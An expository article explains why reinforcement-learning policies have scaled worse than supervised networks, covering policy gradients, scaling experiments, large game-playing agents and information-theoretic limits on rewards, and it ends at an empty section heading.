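# Training neural policies from reward: why it has lagged supervised deep learning, and how auxiliary losses fill the gap

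## Rewards, labels and the parts of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In most modern systems the agent is a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights) and passes the result through a simple non-linear function.

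Supervised learning trains the same kind of network on examples that people have labeled with the right answer. Supervised networks have become much larger since 2012, and have mostly improved as a result. Networks that learn from reward alone stayed small for much longer, and making them larger often made them worse. Explanations for this gap start with what each kind of training can do with a single input.

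### An image and its label

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes is given a photograph of a cat. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The early layers turn these numbers into features that respond to edges, and later layers produce features that respond to larger shapes. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In this example, "cat" gets a probability of 0.2.

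The training program looks up the label, "cat", and computes the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image, y is the correct class, and p(y | x) is the probability the network gave to that class. At 0.2 the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 1 it would be zero. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the loss through all the layers to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the score for "cat" and lowers the other 999 scores, each in proportion to the probability the network gave that class. The correction is available immediately and depends only on this image. The label stays the same each time the image is used, and the correction shrinks as the network's probability for "cat" rises.

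### A game frame and its reward

A network that plays Atari video games can have much the same structure as the classifier. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes one that takes in a frame of Pong or Breakout, in grey and reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The frame passes through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and then a layer of 256 units that carries a memory of earlier frames. The final layer has one output for each possible action and one extra output. Softmax turns the action outputs into probabilities, as in the classifier, and the agent draws its action from them.

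A policy network is a neural network that computes an agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The state is the agent's current situation, as far as the agent can know it.

After each action, the game returns a new frame and a reward, but no label. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) uses the change in game score as the reward and describes such signals as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", with delays that can run to thousands of steps. In Pong, the agent scores only when the ball has passed the opponent, well after the stroke that decided the point, and its paddle movements in between make no difference. A reward of +1 also does not show whether another action would have earned as much or more.

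An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. In the Atari set-up of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent chooses an action every fourth frame, and an episode ends when the game does or after 27,000 choices, which is half an hour of play. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. The puzzles in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) are an extreme case. An agent moves around a small grid for up to 243 steps and receives a single reward at the end if it has met the goal, which it is not told.

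The training data also differ, because an agent's actions determine the frames it will train on, while a classifier has no influence over which photographs come next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently estimates moving left to be its best action. Its training data then come mostly from the left of the screen. If its estimates change to favour moving right, the data will come mostly from the right.

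### Turning rewards into gradients

Because a single reward says little about a single action, reinforcement learning works with sums of rewards. The return is the sum from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards for the present step, the next step and so on, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy notes that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

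A value function is a learned estimate of the return. V(s), the extra output in the 2017 network, estimates the return from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

The policy gradient uses the advantage to train the network. In the form that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, give, it reads:

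∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ]

J is the agent's expected return from an episode, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur as the agent plays. Inside the brackets, ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in weights that would make the action just taken more likely, and the advantage scales that change. Suppose the value function predicted a return of 2, the agent moved left, and the return was 3. The estimated advantage is +1, so the update makes "left" more likely in that state. If the return had been 1, the estimated advantage would have been −1, and the update would have made "left" less likely.

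The formula resembles the cross-entropy loss, except that the action the agent took replaces the label and the whole term is multiplied by a number. Reward determines only the sign and size of that number. In practice, the number is a noisy estimate, because the same action can lead to very different returns.

That leaves the value function, which also needs a target. One option is to wait for the episode to end and use the return that actually followed. The more common one is bootstrapping, in which the target includes the network's own later estimate:

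y = r + γ V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that came next, and y is the target that training moves V(s) towards, usually by shrinking the squared difference (y − V(s))². The agent can learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end. Murphy works through a small example with the corresponding rule for Q. Three squares lie in a row, reaching the goal beyond the last one gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, the move from the last square to the goal has a value of 1. After the second, the forward move from the middle square has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the forward move from the first square has a value of 0.81. The estimate spreads back by one square per episode, so a long corridor would take many episodes. It spreads faster if the target adds up several steps of real reward before using an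 estimate.

A drawback of bootstrapping, as Mnih and colleagues point out, is that its targets depend on the network's weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before training begins. When the estimates are wrong, so are the targets, and every update shifts both. Mnih and colleagues' agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), relies entirely on such targets. Its 4 to 18 outputs, one per action, estimate Q. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. DQN has no outputs for action probabilities, but its estimates imply a policy, and for most purposes it counts as a policy network.

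### Encoders, heads and added losses

Most of these networks consist of an encoder and one or more heads. The encoder turns raw observations into features. A head is a small network that takes those features and outputs, for example, action probabilities or V(s). Each part learns only from the losses whose gradients reach it.

End-to-end training sends the gradient of one objective through every layer, from the action back to the pixels. For an agent that objective is the reward. The reward loss, L_RL, often combines the policy gradient with the squared error of the value function, and both count as training by reward, since reward is the only outside information in either. An auxiliary loss adds something else for the network to predict:

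L = L_RL + λ L_aux

L_aux measures the error of the added prediction, and λ (lambda) is its weight, chosen by the designer. The action head still receives gradients from L_RL alone, and the new prediction head receives them from L_aux alone. The encoder receives gradients from the weighted sum of both losses. If λ is zero, the encoder learns only from reward, and if λ is large, the features depend mostly on the prediction task, which keeps shaping them even during long stretches without reward. The prediction need not be useful in itself, and the designer can remove its head after training.

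Nasir and colleagues use this form in their grid puzzles. At every step, one extra head predicts a short text that follows a fixed template and describes the agent's position, its goal and next subgoal, the effect of its last action, and what it is carrying. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for the image classifier, averaged over the text's 90 words and symbols, of which 24 vary. A full-length episode therefore supplies more than 5,800 varying targets but only one reward. These targets come from the simulator and include facts the agent cannot observe, such as the goal. Self-supervised learning, the more common source of auxiliary losses, instead takes its targets from data the agent already has, such as the next frame.

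Designers have put rewards and predictions together in three main arrangements:

- **Reward trains all layers.** DQN is the standard example. Mnih and colleagues argued that features learned this way may bear directly on telling good actions from bad ones.
- **Reward and prediction train shared layers together.** The UNREAL agent of Jaderberg and colleagues adds several weighted losses to the reward loss. One trains the agent to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, and another to learn which actions would most change each patch of the screen. All of them send gradients into the encoder that the agent uses to act.
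- **Different losses train separate parts.** In the design of Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, a world model learns to compress frames and to predict what comes next, given the agent's actions, and for their car-racing task it receives no reward at all. Only the controller, a small network that chooses actions from the world model's features, learns from reward.

The separate arrangement is older than DQN. An earlier method, which Mnih and colleagues contrast with their own, first trained an autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input from a compressed code) and then applied reinforcement learning to the code. Large language models do not fit neatly into any of the three arrangements. Text prediction first trains all their weights, and reward then adjusts either those weights or a small set of added ones.

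### Test beds

Atari games have been the standard test since 2013. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that the prevailing view before then was that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games. Researchers usually report human-normalised scores, on which random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. A version called Atari 100k tests how much an agent can learn from little experience by allowing it only 100,000 steps in each game, or a little under two hours of play at four frames a step. Murphy notes that this version keeps only 26 games, chosen because existing algorithms could already make progress on them, and leaves out those that demand long exploration.

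In simulated robot control, the agent receives joint angles or camera images, sets the forces on the joints of a virtual body, and earns reward for a task such as walking forward. In three-dimensional mazes, the agent has a first-person view. In the Labyrinth mazes of Jaderberg and colleagues, an apple is worth 1 point and the goal 10, and the layout can change from one episode to the next. Language models can be trained on mathematics problems, writing out each solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and often the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer.

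### The claim about size

Ha and Schmidhuber argued for a small controller because credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, is often the bottleneck. This, they wrote, "makes it hard for traditional RL algorithms to learn millions of weights", so in practice people use smaller networks, which reach a good policy sooner. They put typical networks for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the environment, at between a thousand and a million weights, and the best deep learning models of the day at a hundred million to a billion. DQN falls in the lower range, with about 680,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes in the 2013 paper.

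*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version published later that year, omits the sentence about millions of weights. It keeps the milder claim that a small controller confines credit assignment to a comparatively small search space. Neither version includes an experiment that trains a large network on reward alone.

The stronger wording combines an observation, that reward-trained networks were small, with an explanation of why. The observation could be right even if the explanation is wrong or incomplete, because shifting data and targets, or the small amount of information in each reward, might also have kept the networks small.

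## How network size has affected reinforcement learning and supervised learning

By Ha and Schmidhuber's figures, the largest deep learning models of 2018 had between a hundred and a million times as many weights as a typical model-free agent. Both kinds of network have grown since. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Jha and Kanezaki, 2021) mentions supervised networks with billions or even trillions of weights. Most of the agents surveyed in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) are far smaller. SimbaV2, a recent agent for simulated robots, has up to 17.8 million weights, and a Q-learning agent that learned 40 Atari games from recorded play has up to 80 million. The survey also includes Gato, which has 1.2 billion weights but learned by imitating recorded behaviour, not from reward. Language models adjusted using reward are larger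 still, but most of their training was text prediction.

The difference in network size between the two fields reflects how much each gains from larger networks. In language models, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights, according to the scaling laws that Ma and colleagues summarise. Doubling the network therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and making it ten times larger cuts the loss by about 16%. These gains are small but predictable, so a laboratory can decide in advance whether a larger network is worth its cost.

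Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, note that very deep supervised networks also used to perform worse than shallower ones. Two inventions changed that. Normalisation layers keep the numbers passing through the network on a steady scale, and skip connections add a layer's input to its output so that signals and gradients can bypass the layer. After that, performance rose more or less steadily with size.

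### Three claims about size

The small size of reward-trained networks can support three different claims: that a small network is enough for the task, that a larger one does not help, and that a larger one performs worse. If a thousand weights are enough to make a simulated body run, finding that a million do no better is not evidence against training from reward, because a supervised network on an equally easy task would show the same result. But a larger network of the same type can generally compute anything the smaller one can, so if it scores worse on the task it was trained on, something went wrong in training.

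### How little some tasks need

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies instead of neural networks on six standard locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A linear policy multiplies the agent's observation by a single table of numbers to get the forces on the joints. For the four-legged Ant, which has 111 inputs and 8 outputs, the table has 888 entries.

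They trained the table, M, by random search. In each round the program draws several random changes δ and tries each one in both directions, playing one episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It then updates the table:

M ← M + α × average of [ r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ) ] δ

Here r is an episode's total reward and α sets the size of the step. If adding δ produced more reward than subtracting it, the table moves in the direction of δ. Mania and colleagues refined this method by dividing each step by the spread of the rewards, putting all inputs on a common scale and, on some tasks, ignoring the least successful changes.

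On the Humanoid task, this method found policies that scored over 11,500, the highest published score at the time. It also beat the published scores of Soft Actor-Critic, a leading neural-network method, on two of the four tasks where Mania and colleagues could compare them. It scored lower on the other two, Ant (2,072 against about 2,500) and HalfCheetah (5,024 against about 11,500). Over 100 random seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d.

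Part of the Humanoid score is a reward for staying upright. The figure earns 5 points for each step it does so, which means that standing still for 1,000 steps is worth about 5,000. Some of the learned gaits were odd, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) later suggested that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning to walk sensibly. The experiment shows that a tiny policy could match the neural networks of 2018 on several popular tasks, but it does not rule out better policies. On a later version of HalfCheetah, Ota and colleagues reached 19,210 with a large network.

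MuJoCo agents usually receive compact measurements of the body instead of images. Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018), in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, asked how small a policy could be when the input is a screen. They split the agent into a compressor and a policy. The compressor builds a dictionary of image fragments from the game's frames and encodes each new frame as a list of the fragments it contains. The policy is a single layer with one neuron per action, which gives it 6 to 18 neurons and at most about 3,000 connections. An evolutionary algorithm trains this layer by trying many sets of weights and favouring those that achieve high game scores.

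Cuccu and colleagues compared the tiny policy with networks that had between 436,000 and 906,000 connections and were also trained with evolutionary methods. The tiny policy had the best score on two of ten games, Phoenix and Fishing Derby, and the worst on five. The team had limited computing power and stopped every game after 200 actions, which probably lowered some scores.

The count of 3,000 also excludes the compressor. Its dictionary typically held 30 to 50 fragments, each an image of 70 by 80 pixels, or 168,000 to 280,000 stored numbers in total. The whole agent was therefore not dramatically smaller than its rivals. Only the part that learned from reward was small, and it was enough for a few games.

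### Deeper and wider networks

Ota and colleagues tested the effect of network size by training Soft Actor-Critic on Ant with networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers and 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer. They ran each experiment for a million training steps with five seeds. Soft Actor-Critic trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q, the expected return from an action, and the actor chooses actions and learns to raise the critic's estimate.

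With 256 units per layer, adding layers made performance worse. Adding units to a two-layer network improved it, and widening helped at almost every depth tested. The number of weights cannot explain this difference. Based on the layer sizes, an actor with 16 layers of 256 units has about 1.0 million weights, while one with two layers of 2,048 units has about 4.4 million, yet the wider network did better. For this algorithm and task, the claim that larger networks do not help therefore holds only for depth.

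They then built a much larger agent. Its actor had 13.1 million weights, compared with 96,520 in the original, and each of its layers received the outputs of all earlier layers. A separate feature extractor of 2.1 million weights learned by predicting the next state, and 64 copies of the simulator supplied experience. The best average returns rose from 5,953 to 14,021 on Ant and from 6,093 to 14,858 on Humanoid. Returns changed little on Hopper, the task with the fewest inputs and outputs.

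Size was only one of several differences between the two agents. Based on speeds reported in *A Framework for Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Jha and Kanezaki, 2024), a later version of the study, the large agent collected about 70 steps of new experience for each update, while the original collected one. The researchers therefore also removed one ingredient at a time. Cutting the layers from 2,048 units to 256 lowered the return on Ant considerably, so size did contribute. Removing the feature extractor and training on reward alone also lowered it substantially, which Ota and colleagues take as evidence that large networks are hard to train from reward. This is plausible, but the reward-only agent seems to have lost the extractor's layers along with its prediction loss, so the test does not isolate the effect of the loss.

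The 2024 version adds four robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. Both the large agent and the original used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. On the three harder tasks, which involved pushing, sliding and lifting objects, the large agent soon succeeded almost every time, while the original had still not matched that success rate after 300,000 steps. The large agent learned these tasks despite the sparse rewards, but it again had its prediction loss and extra experience.

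### When a larger network does harm

The clearest evidence that larger networks can harm reinforcement learning comes from Bjorck and colleagues, who took two actor-critic agents that learn robot control from camera images and replaced only the heads. The original heads were plain networks with two hidden layers. The new ones used Transformer blocks with skip connections and normalisation but no attention, four in the critic and two in the actor. In supervised learning, one would normally expect this change to help.

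The first agent, based on Soft Actor-Critic, ran on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. Scores often fell, sometimes to almost nothing, and rose on only a handful of tasks. Increasing the hidden layers of the plain heads from two to four gave mixed results. The second agent used DDPG, a related algorithm, and its scores fell sharply on all five tasks tested. The table gives its average scores out of 1,000.

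| Task | Small heads | Larger heads | Larger heads with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. This limits how sharply the critic's output can change, and so limits the size of the gradient it passes to the actor. With this one addition, the larger heads matched or beat the small ones on every task in the table.

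Bjorck and colleagues studied a task where the larger heads did badly and concluded that training had become unstable, a problem that changing data and targets can make worse. They had checked for overfitting, the obvious explanation, since an agent has little data early in training and a large network might memorise it. A critic that had memorised its data should have a low loss on stored experience, but the larger critic's loss climbed far above the small one's, and its gradients grew and spiked.

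The larger heads failed without spectral normalisation and succeeded with it, although the rewards, the tasks and the amount of experience were the same. This bears on Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation, because neither a lack of information in the reward nor the difficulty of tracing rewards to actions can by itself explain these failures. Both might still limit much larger networks. The experiment changed only the heads, and its largest version needed about 250 megabytes of memory to run, mostly for weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

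### Large agents that succeeded

Three game-playing projects trained networks of more than 100 million weights partly or wholly by reward. All three had unusual amounts of computing power, and each handled the scarcity of reward differently.

OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), had about 159 million weights. It learned Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five, by playing against current and older versions of itself. A game lasts about 20,000 of the agent's steps, so a reward only for winning would be very sparse. The team therefore used reward shaping. They wrote a reward function that also counted events during the game, such as collecting resources and characters dying, and reported that these additions were important for success. They also scripted some decisions by hand, including the order in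 which to buy items. Training ran over ten months, with up to 2.9 million time steps in each update. In 2019 the agent beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

OpenAI Five is the best evidence that reward can train a very large network. It learned its features without human games or a prediction task. But people who knew the game designed its reward, which was much denser than the game's own reward.

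In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games. AlphaStar has 139 million weights, of which 55 million are needed to play and the rest are used only in training. After imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. The main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the agents also received extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games and were penalized for departing from the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data critical. Without it, a beginner would almost never find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well, and building one badly lowers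 the chance of winning.

The largest of the three is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). It has more than 500 million weights, 265 million of them in a Transformer that serves as its memory. It learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, without human demonstrations or shaped rewards. The training program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, so the agent could earn some reward and still had something to learn.

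For its first four billion steps, however, AdA learned both from reward and by matching the action probabilities of a smaller agent, a technique called distillation. The smaller agent, whose Transformer had 23 million weights, had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Distillation gave AdA a detailed target at every step, much like a label. The team used it partly to save computing time and partly because it helped AdA get past harmful features acquired early in training.

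So none of the three learned at full size from the start using the task's reward alone. AdA's teacher did, with 23 million Transformer weights, well above the roughly one million that Ha and Schmidhuber gave as the usual upper end. It also learned to predict rewards, values and action probabilities several steps ahead, but the targets for these predictions all came from reward and the agent's own estimates. Reward can evidently train tens of millions of weights when experience is plentiful and the tasks suit the agent's ability.

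### Whether size still fails to pay

Without special measures, standard reinforcement learning agents often perform worse as their networks grow. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of four algorithms with networks of increasing depth and width. For DQN and its improved successor Rainbow, the median human-normalised score fell consistently as the networks grew. The same happened with PPO, the policy-gradient method behind OpenAI Five, and with PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes adding weights without losing performance as challenging, but lists several methods that now do so.

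Ma and colleagues call scaling an open problem. In the model-free work they survey, extra width generally helps more than extra depth, and too much depth can hurt performance, as Ota and colleagues found on Ant. In one exception they cite, a group trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach goals, using a self-supervised objective instead of an ordinary reward, and improved results by a factor of 2 to 50.

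A few studies have found scaling laws for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues describe one by Hilton and others (2023), in which performance on Dota 2, a set of procedurally generated games and a digit-recognition task improved as a power law in both network size and the amount of experience. This need not conflict with the falling scores of DQN and PPO, because the two studies measured different things. Hilton and others looked for the least computation that could reach a given return, which picks out the best combinations of size and training. The 2025 tests measured how a standard agent's performance changes when its network grows. A larger network can be useful and still make an agent worse if the designer changes nothing else. Ma and colleagues caution that the scaling laws come from selected environments and models, so they may not hold as widely as those for language.

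## How much information a reward carries

Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the small size of reward-trained networks to the difficulty of working out which actions led to a reward. A simpler explanation is that rewards contain too little information. Even an agent that traced every reward perfectly to the actions behind it could learn only as much as the rewards contain, which might not be enough to train a large network. Information theory can be used to measure this amount.

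### Labels and rewards in bits

A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. More generally, an event that an observer expected with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so the less the observer expected it, the more information it carries.

If the network gave the labeled answer probability p, the label therefore carries −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy loss with the logarithm in base 2. In the earlier example the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, so the label carries 2.3 bits.

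With a pass-or-fail reward, the agent gives an answer and finds out only whether it was right. Let p now be the probability that it was. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and happens with probability p. A failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens with probability 1 − p. The average is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is never more than 1 bit, and it reaches 1 only when p is 0.5.

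Suppose a network has to predict the next word of a sentence from a vocabulary of 100,000. Before training, it spreads its probability evenly, so the probability p that a guess is right is 0.00001. The label carries about 16.6 bits and the reward about 0.00018 bits, roughly 92,000 times less. If the network kept guessing at random, it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right word at least once.

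| Probability of the right answer | Bits in a label | Average bits in a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the reward seems to carry more information than the label because the label column assumes that the network's favoured answer was right, while the reward column averages over both outcomes. If the remaining 10% of the probability is split evenly between two other answers, a label carries 0.57 bits on average, against 0.47 for the reward. A label can never carry less than a reward on average, because anyone who knows the right answer also knows whether the agent gave it. With only two possible answers, a label and a reward carry the same amount of information on average.

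A reward carries at least half a bit when p is between 0.11 and 0.89. That range covers 78% of a linear axis from 0 to 1, but only 18% of a logarithmic axis from 0.00001 to 1. The logarithmic axis shows the course of training better if each tenfold rise in p takes about the same amount of computation. In that case, most of the training happens at values of p where a reward carries almost no information.

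It is a simplification to assume that each tenfold rise in p takes the same amount of computation. Under a power law like the one for language models, each cut of a given percentage in the loss multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. Raising p from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cuts the loss by 20%, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts it by 50%, so the later steps would take more computation. The early steps may therefore be a smaller share of the total than they appear on the logarithmic graph, but an agent that learns from reward alone still has to get through them.

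The formula also helps explain two features of the large agents described earlier. An agent that plays against versions of itself, as OpenAI Five did, wins about half its games, and a win or loss carries the most information at that win rate. AdA's training program had a similar effect by choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

### Counting the bits in a training run

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) applies this kind of count to language models that learn mathematics from reward. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a large model by training a small added matrix product and leaving the original weights fixed. One experiment used about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, with a reward for a correct answer. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger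 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which would fit in a file of about 670 kilobytes.

One objection is that each update changes millions or billions of weights, so it must contain more than one bit. Schulman answers this with the policy gradient itself. The update is the product of ∇ log π, which the network computes from its own weights and its own attempt, and the advantage. For a given attempt, the first factor is the same whatever the reward turns out to be. Only the advantage depends on the reward, and no calculation can add information about the reward that was not in its inputs. In symbols:

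I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

G is the update, R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, and A is the advantage. I(G; R) is the information the update carries about the rule, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. Both are conditional on the attempt and the training so far. If the advantage can take B values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the rule, however many weights it changes.

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) derives a tighter limit for problems with a single right answer, where several attempts at the same problem give overlapping information. The rewards for K attempts can show at most which of K different answers is right, or that none is, so together they carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 attempts, that is about 5 bits instead of 32. This lowers the limit for Schulman's run from 320,000 bits to about 50,000, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 5.3 million to about 1.4 million.

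In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information text prediction and reward training provide for the same amount of computation. In text prediction, a token carries up to about 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits later, when the network can already predict much of the text. In reward training, an attempt at a hard mathematics problem may run to more than 10,000 tokens and earn a single pass or fail, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord assumes a million tokens per attempt. Since producing and learning from a token takes roughly the same computation in both kinds of training, he concludes that reward training supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information for the same computing time.

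These figures are upper limits on the information a network receives, and it may learn much less than that, even in text prediction. Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. The figure fits if each weight stores about 30 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per token.

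The limit on the information in a reward can differ just as much from what a network stores. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with the correct answers as labels and once with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods. To estimate how much the model had stored about its particular training examples, they measured how much better it predicted those answers than the answers to unseen additions, then subtracted the same difference in models trained on other additions.

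Training on labels stored about 193 bits in this sense, and training on reward stored about 57. The reward run included 48,000 marked attempts, so the simple count gives an upper limit of 48,000 bits. The 57 bits also don't fully measure learning, because they leave out whatever the model learned about addition in general.

### From bits to network size

Tan and colleagues trained LoRA weights to memorise random sequences and found that each weight stores between 2 and 3.4 bits. At 2 bits per weight, 160,000 weights could hold the 320,000 bits in Schulman's run, and fewer than 3 million could hold DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits. Schulman concluded that even the smallest LoRA setting for a model with 8 billion weights, which trains about 3 million weights, has more than enough capacity. Experiments that train very few weights by reward broadly support this.

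The same reasoning seems to explain why agents trained from scratch stayed small. If rewards supply only as much information as a small network can store, the extra capacity of a larger network goes unused.

Image classifiers are a problem for this inference. ImageNet, a standard collection, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each label carries at most about 10 bits, so together they carry at most about 13 million bits, which fewer than 4 million weights could store at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. Yet classifiers with tens or hundreds of millions of weights have done better than smaller ones. Since they benefited from size despite having so little label information, a shortage of reward information does not by itself prove that an agent would not benefit too.

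One reason is that a network uses its weights to compute as well as to store. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its only outside information was the rules, which are short. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them, so the standard theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it ended up with a large network that played better than any human. To play well with limited computing power, a learner has to find and store patterns, which can take up far more room than the rules.

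However, AlphaZero learned from more than wins and losses. At each move it searched ahead, and the network learned to match the move probabilities that the search produced, which served much like labels. Its success shows that a network can need many more weights than are needed to store the information it receives from outside, but not that the final rewards alone could have trained those weights.

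A second reason is that finding a solution can take more weights than storing it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) describes a method that ends with a few-kilobyte change to a language model. But the method first trains a teacher with no size limit, because reward training with few weights often gives worse results (Bridgewater, 2026).

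The small amount of information in rewards also cannot explain why larger network heads did worse in Bjorck and colleagues' robot-control experiments, because an agent with unused weights should perform about as well as a smaller one.

### More frequent rewards

A single pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode. A yes-or-no reward at each of T steps raises the limit to T bits, as *sft v rl* shows. In Dota 2, a reward only for winning would have supplied at most one bit per game, while OpenAI Five's extra rewards for events during play could have supplied thousands of bits.

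A frequent reward can still carry little information. For example, once the simulated Humanoid can stand reliably, its points for staying upright are almost entirely predictable. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore argues that sparse information is what makes learning hard, and that sparse reward is a problem only to the extent that it makes information sparse.

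Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) directly tested the effect of a denser signal. The company trained a language model on mathematics problems by reward, then used it to teach a copy of the model from before this training. The copy wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored each token by how likely the teacher was to write it. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while reward training had taken 70. The copy could also learn from shorter and fewer attempts, so its training took 50 to 100 times less computation.

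The two runs started from the same model and aimed at the same behaviour, so this is good evidence that sparse feedback slows learning. The saving is much smaller than the difference in bits, though, since a solution can contain thousands of tokens. The teacher's scores also depended on a strategy that reward training had already found. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the computation in reward training goes into searching for such strategies, and that learning one takes little computation once it has been found. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends using sparse reward for models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-by-token scores for passing that behaviour on to smaller models.

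### Information in observations

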